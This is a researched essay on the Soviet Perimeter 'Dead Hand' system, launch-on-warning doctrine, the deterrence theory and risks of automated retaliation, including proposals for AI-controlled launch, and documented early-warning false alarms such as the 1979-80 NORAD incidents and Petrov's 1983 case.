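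Hoffman, who learned about Perimeter partly from Yarynich, gives the clearest account of the human role in the decision. In his account, the Soviet Union planned a system without the men in the bunker but abandoned it as too risky. He calls the abandoned system Dead Hand and the one that was built Perimeter. Separate names clear up much of the confusion, because witnesses who use one name for both can seem to disagree about a single system.

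A reader of Podvig's 2006 article quoted Blair's statement that Perimeter could launch nearly the whole Russian missile force without human intervention. Podvig replied that Blair was mixing different things. Missiles might leave their silos without help from local crews, he said, but a person would still have given the order. He insisted that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'".

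Blair, Hoffman and Podvig all relied on Yarynich, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be. If he was wrong or withheld something, all three could share the same error. But Surikov and Danilevich also said the fully automatic version had been abandoned, and neither was repeating Yarynich's account of the bunkers.

Belyakov's complaint is stronger evidence than any of the interviews. He wrote it in 1985 for other Soviet officials, so he had no foreign audience to impress and wasn't relying on old memories. As head of the military-industry department, he would hardly have complained that the proposal for a fully automatic system was being neglected if one had been operating since the early 1980s. Kataev seems to have worked in the same department, which makes his memory of an operational automatic trigger particularly hard to accept.

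Some doubt remains, because a state can build an automatic mode and leave it switched off. Podvig wrote in a 2025 paper that the command system "has never operated in this mode", which does not rule out that the equipment was installed. The best reading of the evidence is that the Soviet Union fielded a system with people in the bunker and rejected the version without them, but no outsider has been able to inspect the hardware.

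### Did the Soviet Union plan to launch on warning?

Podvig argues that the Soviet Union was not preparing to launch on warning in the 1980s, although American critics assumed that both sides were and that a Soviet computer error could therefore start a war. The Soviet commission that chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate had considered launch on warning and rejected it. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister at the time, firmly opposed the idea. Soviet witnesses cited by Burr and Savranskaya say he forbade officials even to discuss it.

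Podvig's main reason is that geography left Soviet leaders little time to decide. American radars in places such as Greenland could detect missiles long before they reached the United States, but the Soviet Union had no radars so far forward and would detect an attack much later. It later added satellites that could confirm a launch, but Podvig argues that they did not significantly lengthen the time for a decision.

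The Soviet Union could also lose many missiles and still retaliate. In the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and even a small surviving force could do terrible damage. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country that expects enough missiles to survive does not have to fire them before the enemy's warheads land.

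Under the Soviet command procedure, the General Staff would wait after the preliminary command for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders could order a launch. The leaders could also decide not to retaliate, for example if a single missile seemed to have been fired by accident. On this account, if Stanislav Petrov had mistaken the 1983 false alarm for a real attack, much more would still have had to happen to start a war.

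In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing for a faster response, which specialists call launch from under attack. Its leaders would still wait for the first explosions but could then launch while other enemy warheads were on their way. The plan was demanding because missiles had to be able to take off after warheads had hit neighboring silos, so the Soviet Union spent heavily on protecting its missiles and command equipment.

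Korobushin, by contrast, said that his main objective had been a system "capable of launching as soon as launches were detected", and that he believed it had been achieved. Satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before they landed, and radars would confirm their course about 14 minutes before the first impact. The leaders could take more than 10 minutes to decide, the order would reach the launch sites in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. A 10-minute decision would leave almost three minutes to spare.

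That margin would shrink or disappear if a submarine fired from nearby. Korobushin's figures also describe what the forces could do, not what the leaders planned to do. His name for the option, a "retaliatory-meeting strike", does not settle the matter either, since Hines explains the same Russian term as launch under attack in the interview with Surikov. But Korobushin was clearly describing a launch before the first warhead landed, so the disagreement with Podvig is not just about translation.

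Surikov disagreed with both. He told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not trust their missiles and communications to survive an attack. Burr and Savranskaya also found that preemption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980, and that defence leaders had come to put more emphasis on launch on warning.

Even the 2001 book that Podvig edited described launch on warning as part of the main Soviet option. According to the book, the system would not accept a launch order until early warning had produced a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order staff to create the signal by hand. In his 2025 paper, Podvig instead identifies the explosions themselves, rather than the radar signal, as the crucial confirmation. He relies on Yarynich's later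 book and a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, who took part in Soviet decisions about strategic weapons. The change therefore reflects new testimony, but still from only a few people.

Podvig accepts that the equipment would have allowed a true launch on warning, but argues that the leaders did not have to rely on it, which is a more modest and better-supported claim. Nobody can say what they would have done with ten minutes left and radars showing hundreds of missiles. The Russian analyst Alexander Pikayev told PBS that launch on warning was "an unavoidable scenario", because after the first explosions it might be very difficult to send orders to the missiles, a problem Perimeter was built to reduce.

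Russian doctrine now mentions the option openly. The 2020 version reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for it or its allies. In 2024 the government extended this right to cover a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig thinks such statements may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and he sees no sign that the geography behind the old procedure has changed.

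### Perimeter today

Russia's command system decayed after the Soviet Union broke up. Some of its early-warning radars were left in other countries, and most of its warning satellites were at or near the end of their working lives, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. As the economy recovered, Russia deployed new missiles and began modernizing its warning and command systems.

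Most information about Perimeter comes from Russian officials. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the rocket forces, told a newspaper that it was still in service. Viktor Yesin, a retired chief of staff of those forces, warned in 2018 that it might lose its effectiveness once the United States left the treaty banning medium-range missiles. Both statements suggest that the system still exists, but the two men had reasons to emphasize its importance, and no independent source has confirmed its condition.

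In November 2020, President Putin discussed the wider nuclear command system with military officials. The Moscow Times (2020), citing the Kremlin's account of the meeting, reported that he spoke of a hardened command post and urged the officials to keep upgrading the system, however advanced it already was. He did not explain how the new equipment would divide decisions between people and computers. The newspaper added that Perimeter would reportedly launch missiles automatically, so the rejected, fully automatic version still appears in press reports.

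Politicians also use the Dead Hand's name as a threat. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, mentioned it during a public quarrel with President Trump. Trump announced on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark was a reminder that Russia could retaliate after losing its leaders, but he did not reveal whether officers still sit in the bunker.

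The table describes Perimeter as most of the evidence does, with a human decision before the command rockets take off.

| System | What is automatic | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Tracking aircraft, calculating courses and steering interceptors | Identify hostile aircraft and assign weapons |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System | Broadcasting a recorded order | Record the order and launch the rocket; at the other end, check the order and launch the weapons |
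| Perimeter | Detecting explosions and lost contact, broadcasting the order and launching missiles from silos | Activate the system in advance, then decide in the bunker to launch the command rockets |
| Fully automatic version, designed but apparently never used | Everything after activation, including the decision to retaliate | Activate the system; in the timer version, send a stop order in time to prevent a launch |

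## Would automatic retaliation make nuclear war less likely?

Automatic retaliation could make nuclear war less likely if an enemy would otherwise hope to escape punishment by killing a country's leaders. If the country can already strike back without them, automation would add little deterrence and create a new way to start a war by accident. Few people have openly argued for such a system, but the case for it rests on a well-known weakness in nuclear deterrence, which is that killing a country's leaders could prevent retaliation.

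### The credibility problem

A threat to retaliate is meant to prevent an attack. Once the attack has happened, carrying out the threat gains nothing. It would kill millions of people in the other country and might bring more missiles down on the survivors. A leader who cared only about consequences would have good reason not to fire, and an attacker who expects that restraint has less to fear. Strategists call this the credibility problem.

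Creditors face a small version of the problem of making a threat believable. A firm may threaten to sue over a £100 debt, but the debtor can work out that the case would cost more than £100. If the firm has already paid a lawyer to sue every debtor, whatever the amount, the debtor has a reason to pay.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between nuclear powers, looked for ways to make such threats believable. Schwartz and Horowitz recount two of his examples in *Out of the Loop* (2025). In the first, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In the second, two mountaineers are roped together. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, because both would die, but one can edge towards the drop until the risk of a slip frightens the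 other into giving in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

A launch computer could commit a state to retaliation, much as throwing away the steering wheel commits a driver in a game of chicken to going straight. An officer who has to press a button can decide not to, while a program fires when its conditions are met, however pointless the revenge. An unreliable launch system would be better than a reliable one for the kind of bargaining in the mountaineers example, where climbers roped together put pressure on each other by risking a fall that could kill them all. But a state that only wants to deter attacks needs a machine that always fires after an attack and never fires otherwise.

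### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Air Force Magazine excerpted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). His device would cost perhaps $10 billion, sit thousands of feet underground and be able to destroy all human life. Hundreds of sensors across the United States would feed a computer, which would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn wrote that, apart from the danger of coding errors, this looked like the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would be killing himself and his whole population.

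The Hudson Institute, which Kahn later founded, lists six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, "non-accident prone" and controllable. Kahn rejected the doomsday machine because nobody could control it. Such a machine would make deterrence as likely as possible to work, but he insisted that planners also ask what would happen if deterrence failed. With a doomsday machine, one failure would kill everyone, and nobody could intervene. Giving the trigger to leaders instead of a computer did not satisfy him either, since he thought no country would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the world.

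Inexorability and controllability, two of Kahn's six qualities, conflict because retaliation that somebody can prevent is controllable but not fully inexorable. A designer can trade one for the other but cannot have both in full.

Kahn also imagined a machine to punish lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a well-informed computer would blow up the world at the first violation. The Soviets would then hurry to publish their own code. Kahn expected the two codes to conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine.

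In a third design, the Homicide Pact Machine, any failure of deterrence would automatically lead each country to destroy the other. The fully automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet planners rejected was much closer to this than to the doomsday machine. Kahn thought the pact had many of the doomsday machine's faults in a milder form, and that it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. He had once worried that some colonel would write a formal requirement for a doomsday machine, but to his surprise everyone rejected the idea. The milder design did have a supporter in the Soviet official Oleg Belyakov, who pressed for fully automated retaliation in 1985.

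### How much deterrence a machine adds

A simple model, which is illustrative and uses invented numbers, helps to show when more certain retaliation would matter. Suppose that an attacker gains G if no retaliation comes, loses L if it does, and gets zero by not attacking. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at p, the expected value of an attack is (1 − p)G − pL. The attack pays only if that value is above zero, which means

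p < G/(G + L).

If an attacker gains 1 unit when there is no retaliation (G = 1) and loses 9 when there is (L = 9), attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below a threshold of 10 percent. An attacker who thinks retaliation is 50 percent likely expects to lose 4 units and has no reason to attack. If a machine raises the chance to 99 percent, the expected loss grows to 8.9 units, but the decision stays the same. An attacker who thinks retaliation is 5 percent likely expects to gain half a unit, so raising the chance to 99 percent removes the reason to attack. The machine therefore adds deterrence only when the attacker would otherwise put the chance of retaliation below the threshold.

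Automatic retaliation also adds a risk of accidental launch. If the machine has a 0.01 percent chance of firing by mistake in any year, the chance of at least one accidental launch in 50 years is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it is about 4.9 percent. A country that could already deter an attack with a 50 percent chance of retaliation would take on this risk without any benefit.

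For a country below the threshold, whether the machine makes war less likely depends on how likely a deliberate attack was without it. If that risk was 1 percent a year, it adds up to about 40 percent over 50 years, and replacing it with a 4.9 percent risk of an accident would make war less likely. If it was 0.05 percent a year, or about 2.5 percent over 50 years, the machine would make war more likely. Nobody knows either risk for any real country.

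No one knows how an attacker would value the payoffs, either. If L were 99 instead of 9, the threshold would fall to 1 percent, and almost any chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. A ruler who expected to lose power or his life anyway might think he had little more to lose. If G and L were equal, he would attack whenever retaliation looked less than 50 percent likely.

The model also assumes that the alternative to attacking is peace. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that this is the wrong comparison in a crisis, when a frightened leader weighs an attack against the danger that the enemy will strike first. If this leader expects a loss of W from waiting, attacking is the better choice when p < (G + W)/(G + L). With W = 4, the threshold rises from 10 to 50 percent, so a country whose retaliation looks 30 percent likely would be safe in a quiet year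 but not at the height of a crisis.

This change strengthens the case for automation, because more countries fall below the threshold when they most need to be above it. But a machine that might fire at a false alarm also makes waiting more dangerous for the enemy. Because it raises W as well as p, it could make the enemy either more or less likely to attack.

The accident figures assume that every year carries the same risk, independently of the others. A system that leaders switch on only in a crisis would carry almost no risk in most years and a much higher risk in a few. People would learn little from fifty quiet years about how the system would behave when active. The yearly risks would not be independent either, because a software fault would remain until someone found it or it caused a launch.

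### Switching it on and waiting

Valery Yarynich, the Soviet communications specialist who had worked on Perimeter, defended it mainly because it relieved the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on warning, not because of its effect on the enemy's calculations. He argued that leaders who received a doubtful alarm could switch the system on and wait. If the alarm was false, no bombs would explode and the system would not retaliate. If it was real, retaliation would come even if the leaders died, so they would not have to launch early for fear of losing their only chance.

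Schelling worked out the theory behind this 25 years before Perimeter entered service. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." A false alarm becomes dangerous when a leader believes there is no time to check it. If striking an hour early brings no advantage and striking an hour late does no harm, the leader can wait for better evidence. The enemy knows this, so it has less reason to expect a hasty launch or to launch hastily itself.

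He also distinguished between a force that has many accidents and one that is likely to start a war by accident. Keeping some bombers always in the air might cause more mishaps than keeping them all on the ground, yet still reduce the danger of accidental war, because those bombers would survive a surprise attack and nobody would need to send bombers off at the first alarm. By the same reasoning, Perimeter could carry some risk of malfunction and still lower the overall risk of war.

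The argument works only for a system that waits for explosions on the country's own soil. The early Soviet plan with a timer would have had the opposite effect, since it discouraged waiting. The argument also assumes that leaders would use the time. A frightened general secretary could switch on Perimeter and still order a launch a minute later.

Schelling was writing about bombers, submarines and hardened silos that could survive an attack, and he assumed that a person would decide whether to use them. In his account, that decision keeps an accident from becoming a war, and an automatic trigger would remove it. His reasoning therefore supports the version of Perimeter with officers in the bunker more than the version without them.

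### An American dead hand

The best-known proposal for an American system came from the deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time. A hypersonic cruise missile, flying at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, compared with half an hour for a land-based ballistic missile. Stealthy cruise missiles might reach their targets undetected and destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

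Their solution was for the president to approve a set of responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it and send the order. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarized this as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. The president would still choose the war plans, but the machine would judge whether an attack was under way, and a false alarm could lead it to judge wrongly.

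Lowther and McGiffin pointed out that their system would do far more than Perimeter, because it would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Yarynich's argument for Perimeter therefore doesn't apply to their system. Perimeter gives leaders a reason to wait because it acts after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A machine that acts on incoming missiles is automated launch on warning, and a convincing sensor error could set it off when there had been no attack.

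They considered three alternatives. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by moving land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place its own fast weapons near its adversaries, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control. One drawback they listed for the first option was that many Americans would die in the enemy's initial attack. But automatic retaliation would not prevent those deaths either, because it might launch the American missiles before they were destroyed but would not stop the enemy's missiles.

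Lowther and McGiffin had many reservations about their proposal. They warned that AI has failed many times and that a program can't learn nuclear war by repetition, as one had learned the board game Go. Wiener had described this difficulty in 1960. They preferred a narrow system that would match an attack to a planned option over one that would learn for itself. They said their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the country chose.

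In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputed the claim that new Russian weapons would leave a president less time to decide how to respond. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long route, so a president would have more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach Offutt Air Force Base in landlocked Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines could reach Washington with little warning, but they could already do so during the Cold War. O'Brien thought Russia had designed the new weapons to get past missile defences, as President Putin had also said.

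He admitted that the cruise missiles were a real problem, so his reply weakens the claim that the danger is new more than the claim that it exists. His objection to the proposed solution is stronger. Everyone can see every stone on a Go board, but an adversary in a crisis would try to flood American sensors with misleading data. Some of the sensors and communication links would also be lost once fighting began. A program cautious enough to ignore such disturbances might also ignore a real attack, in which case it would do no better than the people it had replaced.

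### Would the enemy believe it?

An automatic retaliation system can deter only an enemy who knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not raise the American estimate of p. The Soviets accepted whatever risk of accident it carried and got no deterrence in return. *Dr. Strangelove* centres on the same absurdity. Secrecy does not remove the benefit Yarynich described, because only the country's own leaders need to know that they can safely wait.

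Lowther and McGiffin write that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If they are right, this would be rare evidence that such a system changed an opponent's plans. But Blair made Perimeter public in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, so the claim is plausible only if American officials knew about the system much earlier.

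After announcing its machine, a state would have to prove that the machine was real. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), points out that no government would show its enemies the source code, because they might find a weakness in it. A government would also be tempted to bluff, since a fake machine could frighten the enemy without causing an accident.

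Rulers' reluctance to give up power makes an announcement of automatic retaliation even harder to believe. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that such a plan would end any democratic leader's career and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over important decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz think that autocrats known to distrust their own armies might be more believable. But a ruler who doesn't trust his generals to retaliate may either prefer a machine or refuse to delegate the decision at all.

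*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an experiment on whether automation makes a threat more believable. In September 2023, the researchers asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. One group read that Putin would make the final decision, and the other read that he had handed it to a computer, which would fire if Russian sensors detected a NATO launch.

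The second group put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the first did. Twenty percent of the second group strongly opposed crossing Russia's line, compared with 10.9 percent of the first. The researchers also questioned 117 members of Parliament in October 2024, using milder wording that did not stress who would make the final decision. Their support for backing down was nine percentage points higher when the threat was automated, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and that this uncertainty made some of them more cautious.

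These results are the best available evidence that automation can strengthen a threat, but the experiment skipped the hardest part, which is convincing an adversary that the system is switched on. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. The scenario also concerned an aggressor who wanted to keep what he had taken, so it is closer to Kahn's criminal code than to retaliation for a nuclear attack. If such threats worked, they could make invasions more attractive. A threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own country is also more credible without automation, so automation has less to add.

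### Losing the power to stop

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argued for human hesitation in "Salvific User Error", an article in the April–May 2026 issue of the journal *Survival*. According to a summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, he concedes that the main advantage of a dead hand is certainty, because the strikes go ahead even if part of the command system has failed. He counters with cases in which someone prevented a disaster by departing from instructions. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov's computers showed five American missiles on their way, and procedure required him to report an attack. He did not report one, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles.

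Orlando believes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, which is hard to reconcile with Podvig's account of Soviet procedure. His broader point, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that an officer who won't start a war because a warning system shows five missiles may also be unwilling to retaliate when the attack is real. The same hesitation protects a country from false alarms and makes its threats less credible, so a designer who removes it through automation also removes the protection.

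A supporter of automation could reply that the two situations are easy to separate, because living leaders would keep full control and the machine would take over only after nuclear explosions had occurred and the leaders had stopped communicating. Petrov's false alarm would not have met those conditions. A power to cancel would not weaken the threat of retaliation if the leaders were dead, since they could not use it.

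This prevents many accidents, but silence does not prove that the leaders are dead. They might be alive in a shelter with broken antennas, trying to end the war after a limited exchange. An officer in a bunker could wait another hour for word from them, or decide that retaliation had lost its purpose. An automatic system would fire, and Kahn's complaint that nobody can intervene would still apply.

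Hackers could also make retaliation less certain. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which experts, officers and officials could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. Many players did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. An enemy that believes it can disable the machine will estimate a low p, even if the machine would otherwise have fired reliably.

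Orlando concludes that letting AI make launch decisions would not make nuclear powers more secure and would expose everyone to catastrophic risk. He still thinks some states may do it, and that an attacker who suspects retaliation would be automatic and free of human conscience is less likely to act. He compares this to the "madman theory", in which a leader gains from seeming irrational enough to carry out a terrible threat. Both claims can be true if suspicion alone deters attackers. A state would then benefit from its enemies' uncertainty, and building the machine would mainly add risk.

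### Submarines and short warning times

Missile submarines offer much of the same deterrence without an automatic trigger. Because an attacker can't destroy submarines it can't find, they don't need to fire quickly. Schwartz and Horowitz call a stronger second strike the surest protection against automated threats, and expect it to reduce the temptation to automate.

Submarines need orders, which a destroyed government cannot send. O'Brien suggests giving each crew a letter of last resort, as Britain does. The prime minister writes sealed instructions for the commander to open if the government has been destroyed. The officers might hesitate, so retaliation would be less certain than with a machine. But in the illustrative model, the chance of retaliation only has to exceed the threshold, and few attackers would risk their country on every submarine captain holding back. O'Brien also recommends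 mobile command posts and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, which would give a leader more hours to decide.

These measures cost money, and not every nuclear state has a submarine force it can rely on. A short distance between rivals can make the problem worse. Orlando mentions India and Pakistan, and says advanced delivery systems could cut the time for a decision to three minutes. No leader can assess an attack properly in that time, so there is real pressure to automate.

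A machine that fired on warning would have the same three minutes and no better evidence. If both neighbours installed one, each would be exposed to the other's sensor errors as well as its own. A system that waited for explosions would not depend on the warning time, but it would need weapons and communication links that could survive the first strike. Schelling noted that better warning and survival compete for the same money. A state that buys missiles able to survive an attack already has most of what automation would provide.

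Russia has a better case for a system like Perimeter than the United States does. Few people in Russia can authorize a launch, and the country would have late warning of an attack, so an enemy could hope that a strike on Moscow would leave the surviving missiles without orders. The United States has submarines at sea and a history of predelegation, so an attacker already has to expect retaliation even if the president is killed. In the model, the United States is probably well above the threshold, and Russia without Perimeter might not be. But Perimeter meets Russia's need while leaving the decision to officers.

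## How often has early warning been wrong, and who caught the error?

Early-warning systems have wrongly indicated a missile attack many times. In the best-documented cases, people dismissed the alarm before anyone ordered a launch, usually by comparing it with other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own idea of how a real attack would begin. The best American figures come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report that Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) wrote after two false alarms that June.

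American officers discussed doubtful signals in conferences at three levels. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at the main command posts, and a threat assessment conference added senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President, but nobody had ever called one. In 1979 the duty officers held 78 display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference.

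In one of those four, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launch. In another, Soviet troops fired four missiles in training, and one seemed at first to be heading towards the United States. The other two began in the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assessed warnings of attack.

### The Moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule, Greenland, raised a false alarm when it picked up echoes from the Moon while scanning for missiles over the Arctic. It had been operating for less than a week. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* adds that NORAD went to its highest level of alert.

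*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified history written for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, is much less dramatic. It records that the equipment misidentified the echoes as a possible threat but predicted no impact points, and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) treated the alarm as false. The history does not mention a maximum alert or how long the alarm lasted, and it contains no sign that anyone considered a launch.

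SAC's agreement added little because its officers depended on what NORAD passed on. Air Force headquarters had rejected a plan to send the radar's data directly to SAC. The missing impact points were better evidence, since the system was supposed to estimate where real missiles would land.

The officers also had good reason to distrust the new radar. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* shows that contractors were still testing the site and had only that month begun building the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms. The Air Force had asked for a system that could reject meteors and atmospheric effects, and engineers later improved its filters to reject echoes from the Moon as well.

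### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) suggest instead that software simulating an attack was running as a test and its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

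Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the President aboard. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. Other warning systems showed no launches. The alarm lasted six minutes, according to Gulf News.

In the best-known story about that night, a military aide, William Odom, called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. But records in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describe an early-morning alarm about a submarine missile off Oregon, which fits the Mount Hebo error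 better than the November one. Brzezinski may have merged two alarms in his memory, so the story is weak evidence that the United States came within a minute of a presidential decision.

The June 1980 alarms are better documented. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had seen nothing. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

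Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The warning satellites and coastal radars, which sent their data directly to each post, showed no launch. The numbers on the other displays did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between SAC and the Pentagon.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros as the number of missiles. The chip randomly turned some zeros into twos. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of outgoing messages.

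On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and SAC received another false warning and started its engines again. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, says officers kept the alarm from reaching that level. The memo is probably right, since the senators' count agrees with it.

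Hart and Goldwater, and later Borning, concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. Starting the engines protected the bombers without committing anyone to an attack, and even bombers that have taken off can turn back.

The senators were less satisfied with what happened after the staff recognized the error. They found an "air of confusion" and asked whether the same people could have recognized a real attack if stray data had come first. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat and stayed up for several hours.

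The chip's random numbers were easy to doubt because they made no sense. The 1979 test software imitated a Soviet attack, so officers had less reason to doubt their screens and depended more on the sensors that showed no attack.

### What Stanislav Petrov did

Stanislav Petrov is popularly credited with single-handedly preventing nuclear war when a computer error set off a Soviet alarm in September 1983. Bruce Blair called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war, but Podvig compared the popular account with what is known of the Soviet chain of command and found the danger "somewhat exaggerated".

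Petrov ran the night shift at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites. A computer reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classed as a missile attack. It automatically sent the alarm to the next headquarters. The alarm apparently reached the General Staff, so Petrov could not have stopped it by keeping quiet. He could only add his own judgement, and he reported that the alarm was false.

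Petrov's crew had checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the satellite picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and that five missiles were too few for one. He also knew that the system, which the military had formally accepted only nine months earlier, sometimes gave false alarms.

The picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, so it wasn't an independent check. It could expose a mistake in the software, but it might not have exposed a fault in the satellites. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, so looking at the picture was the right check in this case. Podvig does not say how long Petrov took to decide.

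If Petrov had confirmed the attack, officers at higher headquarters would still have had to believe him. Podvig thinks they would probably have recognized the error. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and he found no evidence that its officers were preparing to act on this one. At most, they could have asked the country's leaders for the preliminary command, which could not launch anything by itself.

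Podvig relies mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no Soviet documents about such accidents are available. The lack of any recorded plan to act on the alarm is therefore only modest evidence that none existed. Nobody can know what frightened leaders would have done after a confirmed warning in the very tense autumn of 1983. The evidence supports the claim that Petrov helped to stop a false alarm, but not that he alone prevented a war.

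Soviet officers had already dismissed other errors. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked, without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China to every higher command centre. The early-warning army's headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a computer mistook the path of an American missile, used for calibration, for a real attack. Neither mistake set off the launch procedure.

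### A real rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula correctly detected a large rocket rising from northern Norway. Scientists had launched it towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere, and it was much bigger than earlier rockets from the same site. The warning system apparently raised an alarm, and word of the launch reached a command centre in Moscow.

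Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators. It is not known who decided the rocket was harmless, or how quickly.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear terminal to talk to the military leadership during the incident. Podvig doubts it. No knowledgeable source without a stake has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the following day. Even if he did use it, there is no account of him issuing the preliminary command.

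The Russians needed to know what the rocket was for. A second sensor would not have helped, because it would have detected the same real rocket. American officers had the same problem in March 1980, when a Soviet training launch worried them.

### Why a second sensor helps

An accurate sensor can still be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a real attack comes on 1 day in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it would give about 100 false alarms and probably one true one. An attack it reports would therefore have only about a 1 percent chance of being real.

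Now add a second sensor of the same quality whose errors have nothing to do with those of the first. Both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, and both will detect a real attack 98 percent of the time. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real is

(0.98 × 0.00001) / (0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.91.

The second sensor thus raises the chance from about 1 percent to about 91 percent. But a commander who waits for both sensors will miss about 2 percent of real attacks instead of 1 percent.

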